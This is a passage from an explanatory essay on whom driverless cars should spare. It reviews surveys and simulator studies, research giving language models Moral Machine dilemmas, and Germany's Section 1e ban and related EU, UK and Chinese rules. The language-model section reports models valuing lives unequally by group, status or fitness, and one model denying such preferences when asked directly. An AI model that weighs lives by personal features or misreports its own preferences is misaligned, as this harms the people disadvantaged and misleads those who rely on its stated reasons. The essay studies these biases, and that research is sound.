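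Other studies also find some support for random choice. *Do Moral Robots Always Fail?* (2017) reports a survey of 330 people who considered random decisions the most just, although slightly more of them said they preferred decisions based on ethical rules. As Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman recount, Julian De Freitas and Mina Cikara found that people were more outraged by cars that deliberately killed members of a particular group than by cars that chose at random, even when they did not favour that group. This suggests that a manufacturer could face a backlash for programming cars to sacrifice the elderly, in addition to the one Awad and colleagues predict over children.

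Bodenschatz (2025), in *Navigating the social dilemma of autonomous systems*, considers a more practical use for lotteries. Many people approve of cars that minimise casualties but would not buy one that was certain to sacrifice them. A car that chose at random would give its occupants some chance of being spared, so it might be an acceptable compromise.

### Driving simulators

Experiments in virtual reality make it unlikely that the preference for the young came from the Moral Machine's cartoonish drawings, which are far from real driving. *How does the method change what we measure?* (Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues, 2019) reports two studies with a total of 178 participants, mostly university students. Participants approached two obstacles in separate lanes and chose which one to hit. Some versions showed a realistic road through a headset and allowed about four seconds to respond, while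 others described the obstacles in plain text.

Across the versions, participants spared children about 90% of the time and elderly people about 10%. The presentation made little difference overall, although participants in one study spared elderly people more often in the realistic version than in the text version. Giving participants less than two seconds to respond weakened the preference for the young, perhaps because they made more mistakes.

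*Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance* (Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues, 2018) reports similar results from a virtual driving experiment. About 90% of participants saved a child, whether the other person was an adult or elderly, and 72% saved an adult over an elderly person.

Neither experiment offered an equality option. Participants could have ignored age by always staying in their lane, but Sütfeld and colleagues found that any tendency to do so was small compared with the effect of age. Their results show that people also favour the young when steering a virtual car.

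*Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues, 2017) reports that participants in a virtual driving study mostly tried to minimise overall harm, and suggests that this could serve as a guideline for programming cars. But choices made in a few seconds are poor evidence of the rule people would choose with time to think.

### Why the answers differ

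People may choose equality because it makes them look good. This is most plausible for status, since few people would want to admit to valuing executives more than homeless people. Sütfeld and colleagues used a questionnaire to measure how strongly 93 of their participants tended to give socially approved answers, and found that this tendency had no moderate or large effect on their choices. But their dilemmas varied only age and gender and had no equality option, so the result is weak evidence about surveys that did offer one.

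A better test would hide each person's answer. For example, researchers could show respondents a list of statements and ask how many they agree with, but not which ones. If half of the respondents saw an extra statement that cars should favour people of higher status, the difference between the two groups' averages would show what share of people agreed with it. If that share were much higher than in ordinary surveys, social desirability would be a large part of the explanation.

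Framing is easier to test, because researchers could randomly assign people from one sample to the positive, neutral and harsh descriptions of equality. Awad and colleagues suggested the harsh one but report no data on it. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman came fairly close to that wording by mentioning killing in every answer, and majorities still chose impartiality for gender and status. The word "kill" therefore cannot explain those two results, but it remains a serious possible explanation for the age result.

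Awad and colleagues also raise the possibility that people have no settled view. Most respondents had presumably never thought about whom a car should hit, and might construct an answer from whatever the question emphasises. To test this, researchers would have to ask the same people both kinds of question more than once. If someone picked the executive one month and the homeless person the next, the choice would not mean much. If they consistently picked the executive when forced to choose and equality when allowed to, their view would be stable, but neither question alone would capture it.

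People may apply different standards when they pick a victim and when they endorse a policy. David Munguia Gomez and Emma Levine found such a gap in university admissions and hiring. In HR Magazine, they report that across 16 studies with 10,883 participants, people were more likely to choose a policy that favoured disadvantaged applicants with lower scores, but to pick the advantaged applicant with the higher score when comparing two individuals. They attribute this to people focusing on what is fair to the particular person when they make individual decisions. Chicago Booth's *Explaining the Gap between Diversity Policies and Recruiting Decisions* describes a version of the experiment in which the gap narrowed because more people matched their individual choice to their policy.

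Something similar may happen with cars, but it cannot fully explain Bigman and Gray's results. Their forced version already asked how to program cars, a policy question, and the answers still resembled those in the Moral Machine. Support for equal treatment appeared only when they added it as an option.

To separate the two effects, researchers would need to randomly assign respondents to four groups. Two groups would judge a single accident and two would judge a policy, with an equality option offered to one group in each pair. The group judging a single accident with the equality option would be the most useful. If most of its members still saved the executive, but most people asked about policy chose equality, the difference between cases and policies would be real. The 2026 papers that fit moral weights to the old Moral Machine answers cannot separate the effects, because those answers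 were all forced choices.

### Whether a majority wants each feature used

| Feature | Ignore it (Bigman and Gray, second survey) | Impartial option (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman) | Most common slider position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 92.6% | 89.5% | Equality |
| Fitness | 88.8% | Not asked | Equality |
| Status | 84.7% | 73.5% | Equality |
| Age | 61.1% | 41.2% | Favouring the young |

A majority probably does not want cars to consider social status, at least in the US and the UK. The figure in the 2025 study may be lower because the study used a doctor to represent high status, and respondents could value a doctor for saving lives rather than for social rank. There is little evidence about Latin America and the other Southern countries, where respondents favoured higher status most strongly when forced to choose.

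The evidence also points against using fitness to decide whom to spare. Even when respondents had to choose between people, they showed only a modest preference for sparing the fit. However, researchers have studied fitness less than status or age, and a respondent who wants a car to ignore body size might answer differently if asked about someone's chance of surviving the collision.

It is unclear whether a majority wants cars to ignore age. Bigman and Gray found majorities for ignoring it in two fairly large surveys, while the smaller 2025 study found a majority for saving the child. All three compared children with elderly people, where the preference for the young should be strongest. They provide no evidence that a majority wants a car to favour a 40-year-old over a 70-year-old, which a general rule about age would also cover.

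## Language models given the same choices

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from human writing, and developers then train them on people's ratings of their answers. If the writers and raters tend to value executives above homeless people, a model can pick up that tendency without anyone commissioning a survey or deciding that it should. The tendency would also be hard to spot because it would show up only in the model's output, not in an instruction that an inspector could read, such as a programmer's rule telling a car to spare executives.

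Researchers have given language models the Moral Machine's dilemmas to look for such tendencies, partly because the car industry was exploring the use of these models in driving systems. The models' answers sometimes match the preferences of survey respondents and sometimes reverse them.

### Matches and reversals

In *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2023) described the accidents in words and told four models to answer "Case 1" or "Case 2". GPT-4 received 10,000 scenarios, and GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 received 50,000 each. Takemoto then calculated average marginal component effects (AMCEs) as the original survey team had. The status comparison used that team's broader attribute, "social value".

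GPT-4 and Llama 2 favoured characters of higher status, as people did, while PaLM 2 slightly favoured those of lower status. Every model except Llama 2 mildly favoured the less fit, whereas people favoured the fitter. PaLM 2's stated reasons do little to explain its choices. When Takemoto asked the model why it had saved the less fit group, it often answered that fewer people would die, although both groups were the same size.

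*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) extended the test to 52 models. The corresponding human AMCEs are 0.49 for age, 0.35 for status and 0.16 for fitness. Most GPT-4o models favoured the young, but only at about 0.2, and later versions of GPT-3.5 were close to zero. On status, Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the lower-status side, at −0.3, and most of Google's Gemma models were neutral or also favoured that side. Reversals of the human preference were most common for fitness, at about −0.1 for GPT-4, −0.3 for the Gemini family and −0.5 for the same three Claude models. An AMCE of −0.5 means that a model spared the less fit side about 75% of the time.

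Ahmad and Takemoto suggest that the models may have learned protective principles from their training text and applied them too rigidly. That is plausible, but training a model not to demean overweight people could have the same effect, and the experiment cannot show which explanation is right. A reversed preference is still not equal treatment, because a car that steers at athletes because they are fit distinguishes by bodily condition just as much as one that steers at overweight people.

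The results also changed between versions of the same model. GPT-3.5's result for fitness went from −0.2 in March 2023 to 0.1 in January 2024, and the model lost its strong preference for pedestrians who were crossing legally. A carmaker that relied on such a model would have to retest it after every update.

Reversals also occur outside traffic. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compares how models and people allocate donor organs. It reports that models agreed with people when one patient was better placed on every attribute, but that most models went against the human majority in several contested cases. For example, people were sometimes willing to weigh a patient's serious crimes against having dependent children, but the models often were not.

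### The same dilemmas in 107 languages

In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) used a shorter question that named the two sides but left out traffic lights and swerving. They wrote 460 scenarios in English, translated them into 107 languages with Google Translate and presented each to 19 models with the two sides in both orders. They published average figures for seven Llama models, and the table compares these with the approximate human splits from the Moral Machine.

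| | Spared the younger | Spared the higher status | Spared the fitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine respondents | 74.5% | 67.5% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.3% | 65.7% | 70.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.2% | 63.7% | 68.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 77.3% | 70.9% | 69.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 51.6% | 70.3% | 68.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 68.7% | 72.2% | 76.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 61.7% | 71.5% | 66.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 47.7% | 67.7% | 67.6% |

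All seven models favoured people of higher status about as much as the human respondents did, and favoured the fit more strongly. On age, they ranged from indifference to a preference slightly stronger than the human one. The Llama family itself may partly explain the contrast with the reversals in other models, since Llama 2 was also the exception on fitness in Takemoto's earlier test. The shorter question and the additional languages may also have contributed.

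The same model could answer differently in different languages. Llama 3.1 70B favoured fit people overall but was close to 50:50 in a group of languages that included Hungarian and Kazakh. Poor translation may explain some of this variation. Jin and colleagues had people rate the translations in 44 languages, often with only one rater per language, and the Polish versions scored 2.26 out of 5. They found no general tendency for models' choices to differ more from people's in languages with fewer speakers.

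### Closeness to the crowd as a measure of quality

A later study, *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026), compared 75 model configurations, nearly all released in 2024 or 2025. Larger models tended to be closer to the human answers, and a tenfold increase in size reduced the distance by about 21%. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer, especially among smaller models.

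The score measures only the distance between a model's nine AMCEs and the human ones, though the paper describes a smaller distance as better moral judgement. A model that shares the respondents' preference for sparing executives therefore scores better than one that ignores status.

A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that a model ignores age, status, fitness and gender completely and matches the human respondents exactly on the other five attributes. Its distance from them would be:

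√(0.49² + 0.35² + 0.16² + 0.12²) ≈ 0.63

The closest of the 52 models in the earlier study, a version of GPT-4, had a distance of about 0.6. A model that drew no distinction by personal features would therefore have roughly the same distance as GPT-4, which favoured women much more strongly than people did. The impartial model could get closer only by favouring people by age, status, fitness or gender.

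Takemoto acknowledges that the measure reflects agreement with aggregate preferences, not a universal moral standard. Answering consistently can also move a model away from the human average. This is clearest in Jin and colleagues' results, where GPT-4o Mini was furthest from the human answers, largely because it tended to answer the same way every time. It always saved humans over pets, while the survey's respondents did so about 79% of the time. A person who always saved the humans would be just as far from the average on that attribute, and few people would call that a moral failing.

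Country scores raise the same difficulty. Ng and Kasneci adapt the dilemmas to social robots, replacing the deaths with serious but non-fatal outcomes, and use each country's Moral Machine score as the human reference. The score for favouring higher-status people is 0.63 in Mexico and 0.37 in Japan. A developer who treated these scores as targets would have to make robots favour high-status people more in Mexico than in Japan.

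### Exchange rates between lives

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, estimated how many lives from one group a model treats as equal to one life from another. They had models choose repeatedly between outcomes, such as saving some number of people from one country or from another, and used the choices to give each outcome a score, or utility. For each country they then fitted a curve:

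U(N) = a ln(N) + b

Here N is the number of lives, and a and b are estimated from the model's choices. The exchange rate compares the numbers of lives at which two countries' curves reach the same utility. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues add that the same model may deny any such preference when someone asks it directly.

The exchange rate can exaggerate a small preference. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate is e raised to the difference between their b values divided by a. With a difference of 0.23, the exchange rate is about 1.3 if a is 1, but about 10 if a is 0.1. A low a means the model's choices hardly depend on how many people are saved, so an exchange rate of 10 could reflect this insensitivity combined with a slight preference between countries.

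*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) criticizes the forced choice more directly. In its experiment, GPT-4o compared the lives of people from 11 countries. It ranked some countries above others on a four-point scale without a midpoint, but on a five-point scale that included "No preference", it chose that answer in every comparison. The experiment did not exactly reproduce the original method, because it averaged ratings instead of calculating exchange rates, but it shows that the ranking depends on withholding the neutral answer.

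In *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, the pseudonymous blogger Arctotherium applied a similar method to newer models and compared how they valued lives by race and sex. Only Grok 4 Fast valued the groups roughly equally. If the blogger also forced the models to choose, the same criticism applies to these results.

### Neutral answers, refusals and wording

The effect of a neutral option on GPT-4o resembles what Bigman and Gray found in people, but it is harder to interpret. A person who chooses equality may be expressing a considered view or trying to look good. A model might choose "No preference" because training has made that its standard response to any question about comparing human lives, and such a response would not guarantee that it decides impartially elsewhere.

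Models also differ in how often they choose a neutral answer. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gave 24 models the extra answers "Equal preference" and "Depends". When asked directly about preferences, individual models gave neutral answers 48.2% to 100% of the time. Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 mostly still chose a side, while variants of Mistral 3 8B gave neutral answers in nearly all concrete scenarios.

In the Moral Machine studies of language models, by contrast, the models always had to choose one side. A next step would be to give models Bigman and Gray's questions, with and without the equality option. If a model favoured executives only when it had to pick someone, its pattern would resemble that of the human respondents.

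Some models refused to choose, which is reasonable in a chat window but not an option for a car with failed brakes. In Takemoto's 2023 test, Llama 2 gave a usable answer about 80% of the time, and a larger version almost never gave one, so Takemoto left it out. Jin and colleagues found that GPT-3 refused 12.1% of the time and that newer models refused much more often. The newer models usually chose between humans and pets but avoided questions about gender. When the researchers modified four models to refuse less, the answers moved closer to the human ones. Published averages may therefore be a poor guide to the models that refuse most.

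Small changes in wording also affect the models' answers, but less than offering a neutral option does. Jin and colleagues tested five paraphrases of their question on two Llama models in 14 languages. In 75.9% of cases, at least four of the five versions produced the same answer. Swapping the order of the two sides changed few answers in most models, but GPT-3's answers were inconsistent about 13% of the time.

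### From answers to conduct

None of these tests put a model in control of a car. Ahmad and Takemoto point out that a car has to decide within milliseconds, which makes large models impractical. The smaller models that might be fast enough differed more from people in their choices. Jin and colleagues say their work is not meant to encourage using language models in driving.

Some evidence suggests that models' forced choices predict their other answers. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a burning museum, and the largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60% of the time. This suggests that the estimates reflect more than the format of the question. But these are still only answers, and they are little evidence of what a model would do if it were driving a car.

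A bigger problem is that a model may treat people differently when the prompt doesn't state their identity. In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) gave 14 models 100 everyday dilemmas. One version stated each person's gender and race or religion, while another required the model to work these out from a logic puzzle. The researchers compared the model's decisions in both versions with its decision when it had no information about the person's identity.

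Identity turned decisions against the person an average of 4.4 percentage points more often with the harder puzzles than with labels, while decisions in the person's favour rose by only 0.9 points. The difference remained when Shafiei and colleagues counted only the cases in which the model had identified the person correctly, so mistaken identity does not explain it. Three models, including GPT-4o, shifted in the person's favour instead.

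The study did not cover status, age or fitness, but the gap could matter for all three, because a car's cameras would show people without labels. A developer may well require its model to value people equally, and the model may do so whenever a question names the groups. To find out whether it also does so when driving, testers would need to show the system realistic scenes that differ only in how the people look, and measure where it steers.

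## What the German rule forbids, allows and leaves open

Since 2021, Section 1e of the German Road Traffic Act has prohibited manufacturers from putting a driverless car on the road if it is programmed to steer towards older people. The ban goes back to Rule 9 in the 2017 report of the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, which could only advise the government. But the Act leaves out much of Rule 9, including its ban on offsetting victims against one another.

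Rule 9 makes four statements about unavoidable accidents:

- Any distinction by personal features is prohibited. Age, gender and physical or mental constitution follow in brackets.
- Nobody may offset victims against one another, that is, treat the death of some people as made good by the survival of others.
- General programming to reduce the number of personal injuries "may be justifiable".
- Those who help to create the risks of mobility must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

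### Whether the rule covers social status

Rule 9 does not mention social status. Someone could argue that it therefore lets a manufacturer favour executives, because the features it lists in brackets all describe a person's body or mind, whereas status depends on work, money and other people's opinions.

That reading is hard to defend, because the rule prohibits "any distinction" by personal features. If the list in brackets were complete, cars could also be programmed to choose by skin colour or religion, which the Commission can hardly have intended. Its reasons for the rule concern the worth of each individual, and it would make little sense to protect old people but not poor ones on that basis. The Commission may have left status out because a car's sensors cannot detect it.

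The Act is clearer, and its ban almost certainly covers status. Section 1e refers to personal characteristics without listing any, and the federal government's memorandum explaining its 2021 bill introduced the Commission's examples with *etwa* ("for instance"). The memorandum is not part of the statute, so a court could read the term more narrowly, but it would need a reason.

### The hijacked aircraft

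The Commission based its ban on offsetting victims on a judgment about hijacked planes. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Germany passed an Aviation Security Act that allowed the armed forces, as a last resort, to shoot down a plane that someone was about to use to kill people. On 15 February 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down this power, holding that shooting down innocent passengers would violate their right to life and their human dignity, which Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, declares inviolable. The state would be using their deaths as a means of saving others. The court also rejected the argument that the state could kill the passengers because they were going to die anyway.

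The Commission acknowledged that lawyers and philosophers dispute this position, but thought legislators should respect it. It concluded that nobody has a duty to be sacrificed for others, even if that is the only way to save them. It also classified every killing by an autonomous vehicle as a wrong, even in an emergency.

A wrong in this sense does not always make someone liable. The Commission draws a comparison with an airbag that inflates improperly and kills someone. The death is a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything one could reasonably expect to minimise such risks. Similarly, under German criminal law, a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, but a court may find the driver not culpable in the circumstances. In Rule 8, the Commission warns against turning such verdicts into software, because courts judge a particular case after the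 event, while a programmer has to decide in advance and in general terms.

The judgment supports the ban on personal features only indirectly, because the case was about numbers of lives. If saving thousands of people in a stadium cannot justify killing the plane's passengers, then saving one person who is younger or richer presumably cannot justify killing someone else. But the comparison is imperfect, because the people in the stadium survive because the passengers die, whereas a car with failed brakes will hit somebody in any case, and it is less obvious that the person hit is being used as a means.

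### Lowering everyone's risk in advance

Allowing manufacturers to reduce casualties seems to contradict the ban on offsetting, since a car that hits one person instead of three saves three people by sacrificing one. The Commission answers that manufacturers program the car before anyone knows who the victims will be. If a program lowers the risk to every road user equally, it is in the interest of each of them, including those it later sacrifices. The Commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand but reduces the risk of infection for everyone.

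A simple example shows how the argument works. Suppose that a car can hit either three people or one, and that each of the four was equally likely to be the one standing alone. If the car always goes straight, and is as likely to be heading for the three as for the one, each person has a 50% chance of being hit:

½ × ¾ + ½ × ¼ = ½

If the car always steers towards the person standing alone, each person's chance of being hit falls to 25%. All four would have reason to prefer this program before they knew where they would be standing.

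Personal features are also different under this argument, because people do not know in advance whether they will be in the larger group, but they usually know whether they are men or women, and rich or poor. A program that favoured executives would put homeless people at a disadvantage from the day a manufacturer installed it, and nobody could honestly tell them that it was in their interest. Age is less straightforward, because everyone who lives long enough is first young and then old.

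The words "in equal measure" make the Commission's test stricter than one that requires only that everyone benefit. Suppose that driverless cars that ignored status would cut everyone's risk of dying on the road by 50%, while cars that favoured executives would cut executives' risk by 52% and homeless people's by 48%. The second kind of car would make both groups safer than they are today, but it would fail the Commission's test because the benefits are unequal.

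Programs that reduce casualties may fail it too. Someone who cycles to work alone will more often be the person on their own than someone who walks with friends. In the example above, the chance of being hit would rise from 50% to 100% for a person who was always the one standing alone. One could reply that this disadvantage comes from where people happen to be, not from any judgement of them. That distinction seems reasonable, but the reply no longer relies on equal risk reduction.

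The Commission says that programming a car differs from shooting down a hijacked plane because the victims are still unknown when the software is written. But parliament also didn't know who the victims would be when it passed the Aviation Security Act. It could have argued that the Act lowered every citizen's risk, yet the court struck down the power to shoot down a hijacked plane. A better distinction may be that a minister would have had to order the deaths of particular passengers, whereas nobody gives such an order when a car follows its program.

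### Where the members disagreed

The Commission defended programs that reduce casualties but refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It added that a different decision might be necessary if several lives were already in imminent danger and all that mattered was to save as many innocent people as possible. Its members did not fully agree on this and recommended further research.

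Whether the rule allows a car to swerve depends largely on who counts as already in danger. If a car is sliding towards a crowd and can only change which part it hits, everyone in front of it is already in danger, and steering towards the thinnest part endangers nobody new. If the car is heading for three people in the road and could instead mount the pavement and kill a fourth, the fourth person is safe unless the car turns. The Commission's remarks suggest that the car should aim for the thinnest part of the crowd but stay off the pavement. It is unclear from the remarks what the car should do if it is skidding towards a fork in the road with people on both branches.

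The disagreement concerned numbers. In its discussion of dilemmas, the Commission records no similar dispute about age, gender or physical condition.

### Occupants and bystanders

The clearest example of an uninvolved person is a pedestrian on the pavement. The occupants of a car chose to travel in it, so the car may not swerve into the pedestrian to save them. The Commission does not define "uninvolved", and other cases are harder to decide. Cyclists take part in traffic and create some risk, though far less than cars do. A pedestrian who steps into the road without looking has arguably helped to create the danger.

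The Commission also held that nobody may impose a duty on a car's users to sacrifice their own lives, so protecting them does not automatically come second. The two principles conflict in the Commission's own example of a car on a hillside road with children playing ahead. The car may not drive into the children to save its occupant if they are uninvolved, and it may not go over the cliff if the occupant has no duty to die for them. The Commission does not say which principle takes priority.

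The Commission's main point about the hillside is that the occupant of an automated car would die because of a programmer's decision, whereas a driver who goes over the cliff has accepted death. The Commission finds this troubling even if the programmer's decision is morally correct, because people would no longer make life-and-death decisions for themselves. It also warns of a paternalistic state that prescribes the right course of action. This worry applies to any program for dilemmas, including one that ignores personal features, so it cannot be the reason for singling those features out.

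### From Rule 9 to the Road Traffic Act

Section 1e lists the technical requirements for driverless vehicles. One of them is an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

- Its design aims to avoid and reduce harm.
- If it cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, such as life or property, it takes their importance into account and gives human life the highest priority.
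- If it cannot avoid endangering some human life or other, it provides for no "further weighting" by personal characteristics.

The word "further" seems to refer back to the ranking of interests. A car has to put life above property, but may not go on to rank one person's life above another's.

The German government writes in its memorandum that any law on dilemmas must comply with the guarantee of human dignity in Article 1 of the Basic Law and the right to life and physical integrity in Article 2. It decided against rules for particular dilemmas because they could never cover every case, and preferred a general framework for programmers.

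A government decree added detail in 2022. Commentators call one of its provisions the "Mercedes rule" because a Mercedes representative had said that the company's cars would put their occupants first. The table compares Rule 9 with the Act and the decree.

| Issue | Rule 9 | Act and decree |
|---|---|---|
| Personal features | No distinction in unavoidable accidents | No weighting if danger to human life is unavoidable |
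| Offsetting victims | Prohibited | No provision |
| Reducing the number of injuries | "May be justifiable" | General requirement to reduce harm, with no rule about numbers |
| Occupants and others | Those who create the risk must not sacrifice the uninvolved | Protection of others must not rank below protection of the occupants |

The Act's ban is narrower than Rule 9 in one respect, because it applies only if human lives are in danger. If a slow shuttle bus were bound to bruise either a teenager or a pensioner, section 1e would not expressly stop it from choosing by age. But the ban does not require certain death, so it can apply to real accidents, in which the software has only estimates.

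It also covers only vehicles that drive without a driver in an approved area. The Act has separate requirements for cars that drive themselves in some conditions while a person stays ready to take over. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages list six of these, such as obeying traffic rules and giving the driver enough warning, and none concerns whom to spare. This gap matters little at present because Mercedes-Benz and BMW, which had approval for such systems, announced in early 2026 that they would stop offering them, citing high costs and low demand.

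The Bundesregierung's bill also allowed army, police, fire and rescue vehicles to depart from the technical requirements when strictly necessary for their duties. The fire service's duties seem unlikely to require programming a fire engine to select whom to hit by age, and the constitution would bind the fire service anyway.

### Declaring and checking compliance

Under the German government's bill, a manufacturer must make a binding declaration that its vehicle meets the requirements of section 1e. The declaration goes to the Federal Motor Transport Authority (Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt) and into the operating manual, where the government hoped it would help users trust the vehicle. The authority grants an operating permit if the vehicle meets the technical requirements and the manufacturer has made the declaration.

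The government expected the authority to check vehicles against UN technical rules, but in 2021 UN bodies were still writing the rules for driverless vehicles. For a transitional period, the authority could therefore accept the manufacturer's declaration on any requirement it could not yet check.

The ban on weighting is probably one of the harder requirements to check, because a system that has learned to drive from examples may, like the language models discussed earlier, favour some people without any written instruction. The authority could look for this in simulated accidents, but it would need about 1,600 trials with each group to detect reliably that a system hits pensioners in 55% of cases and younger adults in 50%.

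Accident records would not reveal much either. The German government's bill required the vehicle's keeper to store data on accidents, near misses and unplanned swerves, including speed, acceleration, position, weather and the software version. The required data did not include how the system classified the people in front of it or which other courses it evaluated. An investigator who suspected a breach would probably have to obtain the software from the manufacturer and reconstruct the accident.

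### Changes up to late 2026

The ban itself does not appear to have changed. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages still described it as current law in May 2026.

In January, the federal government proposed a change to a neighbouring provision as part of its fifth bill to amend the Road Traffic Act, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026). A vehicle with EU type approval would no longer need a separate German operating permit, but the technical requirements, including the ban, stayed as they were. The Bundestag passed the bill with some amendments on 26 March, and the Bundesrat, which represents the federal states, consented on 8 May.

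Another bill followed in August. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Bürokratierückbau im Verkehrsbereich* (2026) aims to cut red tape in transport. It would amend the Road Traffic Act's provisions on driving licence checks and online vehicle registration, but not section 1e.

The new approval route is unlikely to weaken the ban. A vehicle with EU approval must still meet the technical requirements of section 1e, and the EU regulation contains an almost identical ban.

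### Hard cases

Rule 9 allows a car to slow down for children it detects near a school, because nobody is about to be hit. The Commission separately calls for cars that drive defensively and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users.

A car passing between a child and an adult might move closer to the adult. If it did so because children are more likely to run into the road, it would only be evening out the two risks. If it accepted a greater risk to the adult because the adult's life counted for less, it would be acting on the judgement that Rule 9 excludes. But neither Rule 9 nor section 1e clearly applies, because the car could avoid the danger by stopping.

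Treating cyclists as more vulnerable than people in cars is compatible with the ban, because anyone on a bicycle would get the same treatment. If the cyclist and the driver changed places, the driver would get the extra protection.

Vulnerability can also come from a person's body. An 80-year-old pedestrian is more likely to die from a given impact than a 30-year-old. A program that used this fact to minimise deaths would steer towards the younger person, the opposite of what most survey respondents chose. It would still distinguish by age, even though its only aim was to save lives. The ban therefore limits how accurately a car may predict the harm it will do.

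It is unclear whether the ban covers helmets. A cyclist with a helmet is more likely to survive a crash, so a program that minimised expected deaths might steer towards cyclists who wear one, putting them at greater risk for being careful. A helmet is not obviously a personal feature, so one could argue that the ban does not cover it.

A sensor that detects some groups less well is the most difficult case, because nobody has decided to treat anyone differently. Suppose a system fails to detect 1% of adults and 4% of children in time to brake. It probably complies with Section 1e, which prohibits *providing for* a weighting and so seems to require some element of design. But the manufacturer could hardly claim to have lowered everyone's risk equally.

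Other duties may help close such gaps. The German government's bill required manufacturers to assess their vehicles' risks, and the Commission wants them to keep improving their systems, including those already on the road. A manufacturer that knew about the 4% and ignored it would also come closer to providing for unequal treatment. To find and close these gaps, engineers have to record the ages of the people in their tests. This distinguishes people by age, but not in an accident and not to anyone's disadvantage.

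### How much the Act leaves to manufacturers

The Act omits Rule 9's provisions on the number of victims. It neither prohibits offsetting victims against one another nor requires a car to save the larger group. The legal scholar Kirchmair, who co-wrote two of the survey papers discussed earlier, argues that the Act therefore leaves the central dilemma unregulated.

Suppose a car with failed brakes is heading for five people and could swerve into one. One company might program the car to swerve, another to stay on course and another to choose at random. Section 1e does not clearly exclude any of these programs. The requirement to reduce harm may seem to favour swerving, but it is unclear whether this extends to killing someone who would otherwise have been safe. The Ethics Commission could not agree on questions of this kind.

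Kirchmair objects that private companies would then be making decisions about life and death. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires states to take reasonable measures to protect life, as well as not to take it themselves. Kirchmair concludes that legislators must choose a rule and justify it, because people die under every option. The state shares responsibility for one death if the law requires a car to swerve into one person to avoid five, and it lets the five die if the law forbids swerving. Choosing at random would, over many accidents, kill more people than always saving the larger group.

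Kirchmair also considers some of the Commission's comparisons misleading. Shooting down a plane is a deliberate and almost certain killing, while a car's software compares probabilities. The Commission also likened dilemmas to a criminal-law case that Hans Welzel devised in 1951, in which a railway official diverts a runaway goods wagon away from a full passenger train and kills three workers. Welzel asked whether the official was culpable, which is a different question from what rule a legislator should write for every car. This criticism is only partly fair, since the Commission made much the same distinction in Rule 8.

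Kirchmair leans towards protecting the larger group, possibly even if the person in the smaller group is almost certain to die. The argument is close to the Commission's. People on the roads share the risks of traffic, and if they did not know which group they would be in, they would have reason to prefer the rule that saves more of them. Other European countries may be freer than Germany to adopt such a rule, because the Convention has no explicit guarantee of human dignity like the one in the Basic Law.

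The government justified its restraint by saying that detailed rules would always be incomplete. That is a good argument against legislating for every scenario, but a weaker one for leaving out the number of people at risk altogether, since the choice between a larger and a smaller group is the most obvious dilemma.

Even so, a rule about numbers would be harder to write than it looks, because Parliament would have to decide whether to minimise the number of people endangered or the expected number of deaths. Suppose a car can steer towards two people who would each have a 30% chance of dying, or towards one person who would have a 90% chance. Steering towards the one endangers fewer people, but steering towards the two causes fewer deaths on average (0.6 instead of 0.9). If Parliament chose expected deaths, it would also have to specify what information a car may use to estimate them, because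 the best estimate would depend on people's age and health.

None of this is an argument against the ban on using personal features. Parliament could require cars to save the larger group and still prohibit any distinction based on who is in it.

### Rules in the EU, the UK, China and the UN

The EU has adopted the German approach to personal characteristics. Its 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles prohibits weighting people by these characteristics when a risk to human life is unavoidable. Manufacturers may not rank people outside the vehicle below its occupants, and they should take road users' vulnerability into account. Like the German rule, the regulation has no explicit provision about numbers of people, only a general requirement to minimise risks. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, EU approval was still limited to small series of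 up to 1,500 vehicles a year in May 2026.

An expert group appointed by the European Commission had been more cautious in September 2020. It wanted the public to help find solutions to dilemmas and declined to prescribe any itself, partly because a car that normally minimises risk might not be able to switch cleanly to a special program for dilemmas. That is a fair point, but a car that always minimises risk still needs a way to compare one person's risk with another's.

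The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to prepare safety principles that aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act itself has no rule about personal features in unavoidable accidents. The comparison with human drivers offers little guidance there, because even careful drivers have no settled practice for choosing whom to hit.

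UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, requires a system to avoid a collision if it can do so safely without causing another one. It has no rule for situations where every course leads to a collision.

Under China's 2021 national ethical norms for AI, developers should avoid bias and discrimination in data and algorithms. In 2025, the science ministry published ethical guidelines for research on automated driving. Both are guidance rather than conditions for vehicle approval. A Chinese company seeking EU approval for a robotaxi would still have to comply with the EU's ban.

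## Why a majority's preference may not decide who is spared

The German ban would apply even if most Germans wanted cars to spare executives. Elected majorities decide many other traffic rules, such as speed limits, so supporters of the ban have to explain why this rule is different. This matters less for status, because most survey respondents want cars to ignore it when the survey offers that option. But a right would offer little protection if it held only while most people agreed with it.

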